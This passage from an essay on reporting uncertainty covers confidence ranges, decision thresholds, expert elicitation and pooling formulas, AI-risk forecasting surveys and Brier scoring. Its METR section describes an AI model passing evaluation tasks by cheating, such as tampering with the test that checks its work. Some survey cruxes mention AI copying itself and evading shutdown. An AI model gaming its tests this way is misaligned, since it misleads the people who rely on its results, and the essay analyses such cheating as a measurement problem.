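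Hill and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply. In his 2025 slides, Hill still recommended the model for IPCC findings and presented a web tool that draws the nested sets for a group of findings and detects inconsistencies between them. Bradley and colleagues had already conceded in 2017 that one team's "high confidence" might not mean the same as another's, and that the IPCC would need a common scale.

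The critique gives authors good reason not to collect published curves and report the extremes, but it does not show that the trade between precision and confidence is illusory. The reservoir team judged all the evidence under each set of assumptions, so its estimates are at least of the right kind. Like IPCC authors choosing a confidence level, the team had no formula for deciding that the record drought belonged in C3, but it can explain its decision in the traceable account.

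### Higher stakes, more confidence

Hill's proposed rule for choosing a set is that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a belief needs before anyone relies on it. In an example from Hill (2013), a governor puts a probability at no more than 1 in 100,000. He relies on this estimate when he decides about a factory but not when he decides about genetically modified crops, because a mistake about the crops could have grave consequences. His beliefs are the same in both cases, but he isn't sure enough of this one to use it for the crops.

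Standard decision theory does not allow for requiring more confidence when the stakes are higher. Under this theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town with boarding a bus without a ticket. Each has a probable benefit and a small chance of a bad outcome. If every gain and loss from the plant were 100,000 times as large as its counterpart on the bus, the theory would lead to the same choice in both cases.

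We can apply Hill's rule to the reservoir. A pipeline would cost the town €8 million and prevent a loss of €40 million if the reservoir ran dry, so it is worth building if the chance of that is above 20% (8 ÷ 40). Suppose the town judges each option by its worst expected result in the chosen set, one of several decision rules that fit Hill's proposal. Without the pipeline, the results are:

| Set | Highest probability | Expected loss | Build the pipeline for €8 million? |
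|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 15% | €6 million | No |
| C2 | 25% | €10 million | Yes |
| C3 | 40% | €16 million | Yes |

A golf club that draws on the same reservoir could buy an €8,000 tank to protect turf worth €40,000. Its threshold is also 20%, but a mistake would cost it a thousandth of what it would cost the town. Because they need different levels of confidence, the club could reasonably use C1 and not buy the tank while the town uses C3 and builds the pipeline, even though they agree about the evidence.

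The outcome also depends on the decision rule. The town might instead choose an option only if it is better at every probability in the set. Under C1 it would still reject the pipeline, but under C2 and C3 neither option would qualify, since the pipeline is a poor investment at 8% and a good one at 25%. More confidence can therefore leave a decision-maker without a recommendation, so that she needs some other reason to choose.

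In Hill's approach, experts supply the nested sets, because these describe the evidence. Policymakers decide how much confidence a given decision needs, because that depends on how willing they are to gamble on weakly supported beliefs. Experts who report only one range partly make that choice for the policymakers.

### The case for one precise number

Some philosophers reject the whole approach. John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, advises people making climate policy to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". In his view, the town should settle on one probability, perhaps 13%, and not build the pipeline, because the expected loss of €5.2 million is less than the pipeline would cost. If this seems wrong because the town dreads a dry summer so much, then €40 million must be too low an estimate of the harm, and the town should raise that figure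 rather than use a higher probability.

Hill replies that people can reasonably be more careful with large bets than with small ones, even at the same odds. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. Someone might pay no more than $100,000 for a ticket that pays $1 million if the next ball drawn is black, since she can count on only 10 black balls. For a ticket that pays $1, she might pay well over 10 cents. Hill also argues that valuing the outcomes differently cannot reproduce this dependence on the stakes.

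People have long disputed whether such a person is rational, but an assessment body does not have to settle the question. It can provide a best estimate for readers who need one number for an expected-value calculation, and ranges for readers who follow Hill. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report does both for climate sensitivity, giving a best estimate of 3°C alongside the ranges.

A practical objection to widening is that it can also leave readers less informed. Forecasters often round a number or replace it with a vague phrase to show that they are guessing. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2023) discusses a forecaster who thinks there is a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan that year. If she writes "10%" or "pretty unlikely", she seems more modest, but her readers lose some of what she knows. Lewis recommends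 keeping the 12% and adding how resilient it is to new information.

This is good advice for one forecaster with one best guess. It works less well for a team whose members would defend different numbers, because a single figure hides their disagreement. The reservoir team could still use part of it by writing "about 13%, but a dry winter could raise this to 25%". The town would then know what to watch for and how far the estimate might move.

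### One report for many readers

Hill's rule assumes that somebody knows what is at stake. An international assessment is written for governments, cities and companies that face very different decisions, many of which its writers will never hear about. Bradley and colleagues point out that when IPCC authors publish a range at a single confidence level, readers may take it as the right one for their own purposes. Authors who choose the statement they find most informative are also choosing how cautious their readers will be, perhaps without realizing it.

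Bradley and colleagues suggest that policymakers could tell authors at the start of an assessment which confidence levels would be most useful. Authors could also report the same outcome at more than one level, for example that a climate sensitivity above 6°C has a chance of less than 10% (medium confidence) and less than 20% (high confidence). Bradley and colleagues had found no such pair in an IPCC report, although nothing in the guidance rules it out. They accept that authors could not do this at every level for every finding.

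A second range also lets advocates choose which one to quote. Opponents of the pipeline would quote "10 to 15%" and its supporters "up to 40%". Putting both ranges in one sentence would make selective quotation harder but wouldn't prevent it.

### What people want from an estimate

Most people dislike very wide ranges, even accurate ones. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster describe a trade-off in which coarse estimates are more likely to be accurate but are less informative. They examined this trade-off in three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference.

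In conversation, a narrow range can be more useful than one that is more certain to be right. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* gives the example of a guest who says he will arrive for dinner at "5:30ish". He could be more certain of being right if he said "between 5 and 8", but his host would not know when to start cooking. A reader of the essay objected that when researchers ask for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the answer, people should give a wider range than they usually would.

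People who want higher confidence mostly do not widen their ranges enough. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that the ranges people call 90% certain typically contain the true value about half the time. The researchers asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the industry and the university. On their own subject, people gave ranges that were centred closer to the truth, but they also made those ranges narrower, which cancelled out the gain in accuracy. Experts and novices were therefore about equally overconfident.

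An expert's narrow range therefore doesn't prove that she is right. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items (1997)* reports that people who gave narrower ranges were right less often than those who gave wider ones, but that questions with narrower average ranges were answered correctly more often. An assessment team should thus put more trust in narrow ranges when all its experts give them for a question than when only one does.

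Sometimes no range is both informative enough to be useful and likely enough to be correct. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people with moderate or good knowledge can choose a level of detail that meets both requirements. People with little knowledge cannot, because any answer precise enough to be useful is too likely to be wrong. Participants in this position often gave the informative answer anyway, although they were free to be vaguer. When they were allowed to answer "don't know", they could avoid the conflict. IPCC authors in the same position can use the summary terms instead.

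### The interval score

Statisticians have a formula that rewards a forecaster for a narrow range and penalises her for missing the truth. Suppose that her range runs from *l* to *u* and should contain the true value with probability 1 − *α*. Her interval score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (the distance by which the true value falls outside the range)

and a lower score is better. For a 90% range, *α* is 0.1, so every centimetre by which she misses costs as much as 20 centimetres of width.

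Suppose two engineers give 90% ranges for how far the water in a reservoir will fall in June. One says 40 to 60 cm and the other says 30 to 90 cm. Each engineer's score is the width of the range in centimetres plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the water falls by 65 cm, the first engineer scores 20 + (20 × 5) = 120 and the second scores 60, so the wider range does better. If it falls by 55 cm, both ranges contain the result, and the narrower range does better, with a score of 20 against 60.

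The formula also shows when to stop widening. If the first engineer raises her upper limit by 1 cm, she always adds 1 point to her score, but she saves 20 points if the true value lies beyond the new limit. The change is worthwhile as long as she thinks the chance of this is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so she gets the best expected score by giving an honest 90% range, with a 5% chance of a miss on each side.

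For a 66% range, the IPCC's minimum for "likely", each centimetre by which the true value falls outside the range counts as much as only about 6 centimetres of width, and an assessor should stop widening the range when the chance of a miss is 17% on each side. A more severe penalty for misses therefore justifies a wider range, which agrees with Hill's rule about stakes.

The score works only for quantities that somebody will eventually measure. If the team puts the chance of a dry reservoir at 8 to 25%, it can see after the summer whether the reservoir ran dry, but not whether the chance was in that range.

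### Tests for choosing a range

A reader can decide just as well with a wider range if all of it lies on the same side of her decision threshold. The town could avoid the same €40 million loss by keeping water tankers on standby for €2 million. This is worthwhile if the chance of a dry reservoir is above 5%, and every range in the table starts at 8% or more. The team can therefore report 8 to 40% with high confidence, and the town can hire the tankers without waiting for a better estimate.

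The pipeline's 20% threshold falls inside the two wider ranges. The narrow range, C1, is entirely below it, but only because it leaves out two of the less plausible estimates. The team should not publish the narrow range just because it gives a clear answer. It can help more by explaining what would push the probability above 20%, such as a dry winter, so that the town knows which evidence to look for before it decides.

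It also matters whether the town can correct a mistake. If a pipeline ordered in March would be ready by summer, the town could act on the low-confidence range now and change its decision after the winter. If construction takes a year, waiting until March would mean having no pipeline that summer, so the town needs a range it can trust now. Building too much can also be hard to undo, so the risk of an irreversible mistake is not always a reason to choose the more expensive option.

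A range is too wide if no plausible reader would do anything differently after seeing it. The town would learn almost nothing from "between 2 and 90%". Assessors can then try a one-sided claim, such as "at least 2%", which may be enough for a reader who would act on a very low probability. They can also estimate the probability of a less specific outcome, since they may know more about a water shortage than about an empty reservoir. If neither helps, they should describe the evidence and say that they cannot estimate the probability.

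Two ranges are worth publishing when an important threshold lies inside the wide range but outside the narrow one. The team knows that the pipeline is under discussion and that its threshold is 20%, so it might write: "Our most plausible estimates put the chance at 10 to 15%, but we have low confidence in so narrow a range. We have high confidence that it is between 8 and 40%." If all the known thresholds are below 8% or above 40%, the wide range is enough.

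### Sea-level rise to 2100

In its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), the IPCC gave two ranges for how much higher the global mean sea level would be in 2100 than in 1995–2014 under very high emissions. It called the first, 0.63 to 1.01 metres, "likely" and gave it medium confidence. The second, 0.63 to 1.60 metres, included poorly understood ice-sheet processes, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs in Antarctica, and the IPCC gave it low confidence. The IPCC also said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

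The wider range has the lower grade, which only appears to reverse the trade. "Low confidence" describes how well scientists understand the added processes, not how likely sea level is to stay within that range. To see this, we can treat the two projections as probability functions and compare how much probability each gives to each range. Both ranges run from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, so each projection gives its own range about 66%.

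| Rise by 2100 | First projection | Projection with the added ice processes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63–1.01 m | About 66% | Less than 66% |
| 0.63–1.60 m | More than 66% | About 66% |

The rise is "likely" to be 0.63 to 1.01 metres only under the first projection, but it is "likely" to be 0.63 to 1.60 metres under both. The claim with the wider range therefore has higher confidence in the nested-sets model. A planner who ignores 1.60 metres because it is labelled "low confidence" has misunderstood the label.

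The difference matters for a city considering a barrier that protects against 1.2 metres of sea-level rise. Under the first projection, the chance of a larger rise by 2100 is below 17%. Under the second, it is above 17%, though below 50%, since the median is 0.88 metres. If the city would accept a 17% chance, the barrier is adequate only under the first projection.

The city may be able to put off choosing between the projections by building for 1.2 metres on foundations strong enough to carry a higher barrier, then raising the barrier if the ice sheets retreat quickly. The owner of a new power station on the same coast cannot raise the ground under the reactor later, and so has more reason to plan for the wider range now. The IPCC published both projections, so each can find the figures they need, but it would have made this easier by explaining that the low confidence grade applied to the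 ice processes.

### METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol

A range can also be wide because people have not agreed on what to measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and did not consider them robust.

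An invented example shows why the scoring matters. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person about ten hours. It completes 45 properly, fails 40, and gets a passing score on the other 15 by cheating, for instance by tampering with the test that checks its work.

| Treatment of the 15 cheating attempts | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 45% (45 of 100) | Less than ten hours |
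| Leave out | 53% (45 of 85) | More than ten hours |
| Count as successes | 60% (60 of 100) | More than ten hours |

If the success rate changes only slowly as tasks get longer, these differences can move the 50% point a long way. More attempts would make each percentage more reliable but would not make the three converge, because they measure different things. The first measures how often the model does the work as intended, and the third measures how often it gets a passing score by any means. Leaving out the cheating attempts means assuming that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

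An assessment body could report one range from the lowest value to the highest and give it a higher confidence grade than any of the three values. But a reader might take the middle of that range as the best estimate, and it may not answer anyone's question. An employer deciding how much work to delegate needs the value that counts cheating as failure. That value could be too low for a security team worried about what the model might achieve by breaking the rules.

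The threshold test still applies. Suppose a government planned to require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above one working day. If all three values were above that, the government could act without settling how to score cheating. If only some were, a wider range would not help. The government would have to say whether its rule counted only honest work or any work that passed the test, even by cheating, and the assessors could then give it the matching value.

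## Combining experts who disagree

Experts can seem to disagree because they have different events in mind. In 2026 two groups of researchers published experts' estimates of serious harm from AI. One set comes from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, reported in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, and the other from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

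| Study | What counted as the harm | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | Above 10% by 2030 for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |
| Institute, "harm event" | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 |
| Institute, "catastrophe" | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, 1% if it progresses rapidly |

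A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count in the first two rows but not in the third. The MIT panel's 10% and the institute's 1% therefore do not contradict each other, and averaging them would not give the probability of any event.

A panel should agree on the event, the period and the conditions before anyone gives a number. It must also check that the answers measure what it means to report. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what percentage of their fellow panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best match for reality. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to human-level AI. Another complaint was that the institute had reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. An expert who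 was sure that 30% of her colleagues would choose "rapid" would answer 30%, however likely she thought rapid progress was. The institute agreed to correct the wording.

### Private estimates, discussion, second estimates

Once the question is settled, a panel can simply talk until it agrees, but the result may depend on who speaks first. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, complain that people who manage natural resources often get expert judgments by informal and largely untested methods, despite evidence that structured ones improve them. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". A panel that follows it goes through these steps:

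1. The organisers explain the question and revise it if the experts find it unclear. In a survey of African wildlife, *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts met online for an hour, and their comments often led the organisers to regroup the species.
2. Each expert privately writes down a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, with reasons.
3. The organisers circulate the estimates without names, and the group discusses why they differ.
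4. Each expert privately estimates again.
5. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula.

In the older Delphi method, experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing summaries of the group's answers. The MIT panel of 272 experts used three such rounds. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also starts with private judgments. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* describes how the experts then discuss their reasons for differing until they reach a consensus. Panel members can explain the resulting judgment, whereas IDEA can produce a number that none of the experts would have chosen.

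For the fifth step, IDEA recommends averaging the experts' lowest, best and highest values, but even this simple formula needs care. Suppose one engineer thinks a repair will take 2 to 4 weeks and another thinks 10 to 12. Averaging gives a range of 6 to 8 weeks, which both engineers have ruled out. Organisers can instead mix the two distributions, which keeps both possibilities. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* calls the evidence on averaging the values mixed and suggests that mixing the distributions may do better, though it takes more work.

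The evidence for IDEA is encouraging but limited. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA performed well against prediction markets. IDEA usually ends in a plain average, so any advantage over averaging the first estimates must come from the discussion. SHELF is harder to test because each group produces only one agreed answer per question.

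### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed questions", whose answers the organisers already know. For each question an expert gives three values, and she should think that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below them. If she is well calibrated, then over 20 seed questions about one true value will fall below her lowest figure, nine between that and her middle one, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above. Her calibration score drops towards zero as the counts move away from this pattern. Her informativeness score rises as her ranges get narrower. Her weight is proportional to

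calibration × informativeness

and it is zero if her calibration falls below a threshold. An expert with very wide ranges may be well calibrated, but she gains little weight from it.

Cooke and Goossens compared this method with equal weights, and with giving all the weight to the best expert, in 45 cases. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's method scored above equal weights in 44 of them and came first in 27. But the researchers scored the results by calibration times informativeness, the same product that sets the weights, so the test may have favoured the method. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites other studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse.

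A simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) suggests why the results vary. It used panels of eight experts, with 20 seed questions and 40 new questions for testing. Organisers often choose the threshold that makes the combined forecast look best on the seed questions. In the simulation, this gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and brought little or no improvement on the new questions. Weights set without that tuning gave a forecast error 13 to 19% lower than equal weights did.

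The simulated experts faced new questions of the same kind as the seeds. Organisers might find such seeds for a panel on volcanic eruptions, but they cannot for a panel on human extinction. They could test the extinction panel on forecasts of next year's AI benchmark results, but nobody knows how well skill at those forecasts carries over to forecasts for 2100. Equal weights are therefore the better default for such a panel.

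### The linear and the logarithmic pool

An opinion pool is a rule that combines several experts' probabilities into one. If expert *i* gives an event the probability *pᵢ* and has the weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, the linear pool is

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₙpₙ*

With equal weights this is the ordinary average. The logarithmic pool multiplies instead of adding. For each possible outcome *x* it gives

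*p*(*x*) = *c* × *p*₁(*x*)^*w*₁ × *p*₂(*x*)^*w*₂ × … × *pₙ*(*x*)^*wₙ*

where *c* is whatever number makes the results for all the outcomes add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event, this amounts to taking the weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds.

The logarithmic pool suits experts who can each rule something out. Suppose a key is in one of three drawers. One witness knows it is not in the first, another knows it is not in the second, and each divides her probability evenly between the other two. The linear pool gives the third drawer 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 100%, which is correct. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the same point with a similar example, and reports that logarithmic pooling has typically done better than linear pooling on real data.

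The same property gives each expert a veto. As *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out, if any expert with nonzero weight assigns an outcome zero probability, its probability in the logarithmic pool is also zero. This is reasonable if the expert has checked and ruled the outcome out, but not if she is only confident that it won't happen.

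### Two camps at 1% and 30%

Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and the other half puts it at 30%. With equal weights, the linear pool is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5%

For the logarithmic pool, the odds are 1/99 and 30/70. Their geometric mean is about 0.066, which corresponds to a probability of 6.2%.

Nobody on the panel believes either figure. If a safeguard is worth its cost when the chance of disaster is above 10%, the linear pool favours buying it and the logarithmic pool does not, so whoever picks the formula also picks the policy. The median, which many surveys report, can be worse still when there are two camps. On a panel of eleven, one change of mind can move it from 1% to 30%:

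| Method | Six experts at 1%, five at 30% | Five experts at 1%, six at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 30% |
| Linear pool | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Logarithmic pool | 5.3% | 7.2% |

The logarithmic pool is also much more sensitive to very small probabilities than the linear pool. If the sceptical half of the original panel said 0.001% instead of 1%, the linear pool would fall only from 15.5% to 15.0%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 6.2% to 0.2%. A panel that uses the logarithmic pool therefore has to know whether its sceptics mean 0.001% or just "very small".

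The logarithmic result can also change when the panel divides an outcome into parts. Suppose the sceptics attribute nine-tenths of their 1% to people misusing AI and one-tenth to people losing control of it, while the worried camp divides its 30% the other way round. If the panel pools the two routes as separate outcomes and adds the results, the logarithmic figure drops from 6.2% to 3.8%, although nobody has changed their mind. The linear figure stays the same, but it depends on whether the panel averages before or after updating on new evidence. If a new test result triples everyone's odds, updating the linear average gives 35.5%, while averaging the camps' updated estimates gives 29.6%. The logarithmic pool gives 16.5% either way.

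A reader who thinks each camp equally likely to be right should use 15.5%, because that is how probabilities combine in such a case. The panel cannot know whether its readers think so. It can give them more to work with by describing both camps:

"Six of us put the chance at about 1%, mainly because the world usually changes slowly and people react to warnings. Five put it at about 30%, mainly because they expect AI systems to become far more capable than people and doubt that anyone could then control them. The first group would raise its estimate if tests showed that a system could evade shutdown, and the second would lower its estimate if several more years passed without such a result."

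As with the reservoir, a government can then check whether both estimates lead to the same decision and learn which tests to pay for. If the experts do not fall into two groups, a chart with one dot per expert shows their estimates better than any summary.

A panel can compare experts' reasons for disagreeing more easily if it sorts them. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Better definitions or data may settle disagreements over the first two, but not over values. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and against it. An expert might assign 10% to the evidence for, 60% to the evidence against, and leave 30% uncommitted. Her answer then amounts to a probability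 range of 10 to 40% for the risk, and the panel can see how much of that range comes from a lack of evidence.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has done the most to measure how experts disagree about AI risk. From June to October 2022, it ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. About half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or related subjects, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting questions that resolve within about two years. Participants forecast privately, discussed their reasons in teams and could earn money by persuading others.

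The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* put the risk of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. A reader quoted figures below the announcement in which superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%. IDM wrote that the tournament had put this risk near 3%. That must be the experts' estimate, and IDM's readers could not tell from it that nearly half the participants belonged to a group whose estimate was about an eighth as high.

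Few participants changed their minds. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesian theory prescribes, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought and had little fear of being embarrassed by the outcome in 2100. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

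Some participants had simpler explanations. One had never seen a comment thread change anyone's view on something so complex. Another waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by then. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

Neither group's median represents a whole profession. Readers of the full report noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The question format may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute staff member thought the format would affect experienced forecasters less, but nobody had tested that.

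### Pairing the sceptical with the concerned

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and much more conversation, including video calls. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts whom staff at the study's funder and others in the effective altruism community had recommended. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

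| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments. Pooling the two final figures with equal weights would give about 10% with a linear formula or 1.7% with a logarithmic one, so the choice of formula alone changes the result sixfold.

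Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Differing expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. The institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap. These cruxes included whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

The two groups agreed on a good deal. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned put it at 40%. They differed mostly on timing and on how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. The concerned gave a median date of 2045 for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future, and the sceptics gave 2450. Averaging the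 two dates gives about 2247, roughly two centuries from either group's answer.

An assessment body could therefore have published the first two points as shared findings and reported the two camps' views separately on the rest. Even that would now be a record of what 22 selected people thought in spring 2023. Their stubbornness was not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and the rest called it complicated. Some of this last group found that the work had at least shown when each side's theory held.

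### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

Since June 2025 the institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half of the variation in the forecasts came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers and half from their disagreement with one another. A report that gave only a typical expert's own range would leave out the variation due to disagreement.

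Experts and superforecasters now make similar forecasts about the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would accept before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

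The institute also repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. These modest shifts brought the groups closer together without any organised debate, and may reflect nine months of news about AI.

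The institute asked about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that killed more than 10% of humanity, separately for slow and rapid progress. In May and June 2026, the median expert put it at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Splitting the question this way can show what experts disagree about. Suppose two experts accept both figures, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 80%. Leaving out the moderate scenario, their overall estimates are 2.8% and 8.4%. They would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they disagree only about how fast it will progress.

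The institute's summary gives only the experts' figures for this question, so we can't tell whether the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters has closed. We also can't compare the 10% with the 3% from 2022, because the new figure assumes rapid progress and covers a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far more probable than extinction. For smaller disasters, superforecasters now give a higher estimate than experts, reversing the earlier order. They put the chance of a harm event by 2050 at 70%, compared with the experts' 62%.

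Forecasting accuracy so far gives little reason to favour either the superforecasters or the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more.

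### When one figure is enough

A single figure is appropriate when the experts' estimates differ only through random error. If nine engineers put the chance that a dam will overflow at between 4 and 7%, and none has a theory that the others reject, their errors will partly cancel and the average will probably be more accurate than most of the individual estimates. Describing nine separate positions would only make a small difference look important.

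One figure is also enough when every estimate leads to the same decision, or when an organisation makes hundreds of similar forecasts and can check which pooling method has worked best. Some readers need a single figure even when the experts disagree, such as an insurer setting a premium or an official comparing forty risks in a spreadsheet. The panel should then supply one, state the pooling method and the weights, and print the lowest and highest estimates beside it.

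### Dissent

Private first estimates protect dissenters only until the panel starts to write. Everyone then has to accept the same sentence, and a member who has objected twice may let it pass the third time, particularly if the chair is senior or it is late. The IPCC's guidance note warned authors about this drift towards a shared view. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* gives the same drift as the reason for keeping scores anonymous in both rounds and for not seeking consensus in the discussion. The organisers can also compare the final text with the second private estimates. If a third of the panel wrote 20% or more and the text says "very unlikely", the drafting has removed a disagreement that the experts still have.

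A minority statement keeps a dissenting view in the report. To be useful, it should say how many experts dissented, what probability and confidence level they would assign, their main reason, and what evidence would change their minds. "Some experts disagreed" could mean two out of forty or nineteen out of forty, and they could have thought the risk was higher or lower than the majority did.

ODNI's 2021 summary on the origin of COVID-19 also reported the view of the one agency that favoured a laboratory-associated incident. If it had published only the majority view, it would have looked like a reversal when two more agencies later adopted the laboratory explanation.

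Minority statements can also mislead. If two members out of forty get as much space as the other thirty-eight, readers will think the panel is evenly split. Printing how many members hold each view deals with this. A member with an interest in the outcome can use a dissent to create unwarranted doubt, and requiring reasons that other specialists can check helps prevent that.

A panel can also reach agreement because members who disagreed have resigned. More than half of the experts in the 2022 tournament left before the end, and the median estimate of those who stayed does not show why the others left. A panel should record how many members left and publish the last estimates of those who consent.

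## Whether graded statements prove right, and what biases them

Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can check a panel's probabilities, however the panel arrived at them. The auditor groups all the statements with the same likelihood term and compares the share that came true with the range the term stands for.

### Scoring ten statements

Suppose a port authority publishes ten statements about the coming year:

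| Stated probability | Statements | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 30% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Both shares are ten points below the stated probability, but five statements are too few to prove anything. Even if each of the first five really had a 90% chance of being right and they were independent, at least one would turn out wrong 41% of the time. If the authority had given 100 independent statements a 90% chance and only 80 had come true, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation.

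The Brier score sums up the whole list in one number. For each statement, the auditor takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it came true, 0 if not) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares:

(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.7² + 4 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 = 0.17

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Exaggerating worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.25 if she says 90%.

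Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened. Half of the port's ten statements came true, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Discrimination measures how well the authority separated the statements that came true from those that did not. In its two groups, 80% and 20% of statements came true, each 30 points from the overall 50%, which gives 0.3² = 0.09. The stated probability for each group was 10 points off, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. Combining the three terms gives 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.17. If the authority had put all ten statements at 50%, its forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated but useless, because they would not have separated likely events from unlikely ones.

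### Statements that resist scoring

The IPCC's "likely" is hard to test because it covers everything from 66 to 100%. Whether 70 or 99 of 100 "likely" findings come true, the results fit the definition. Only a share below 66% does not, so the test can detect overconfidence but not excessive caution. The American "likely" covers 55 to 80%, so testing it can detect both.

To compute a Brier score, the auditor also has to replace the term with a single number, and the score depends on which number she picks. If 95 of 100 "likely" findings come true, reading the term as 70% gives a score of 0.11, and reading it as 95% gives 0.05.

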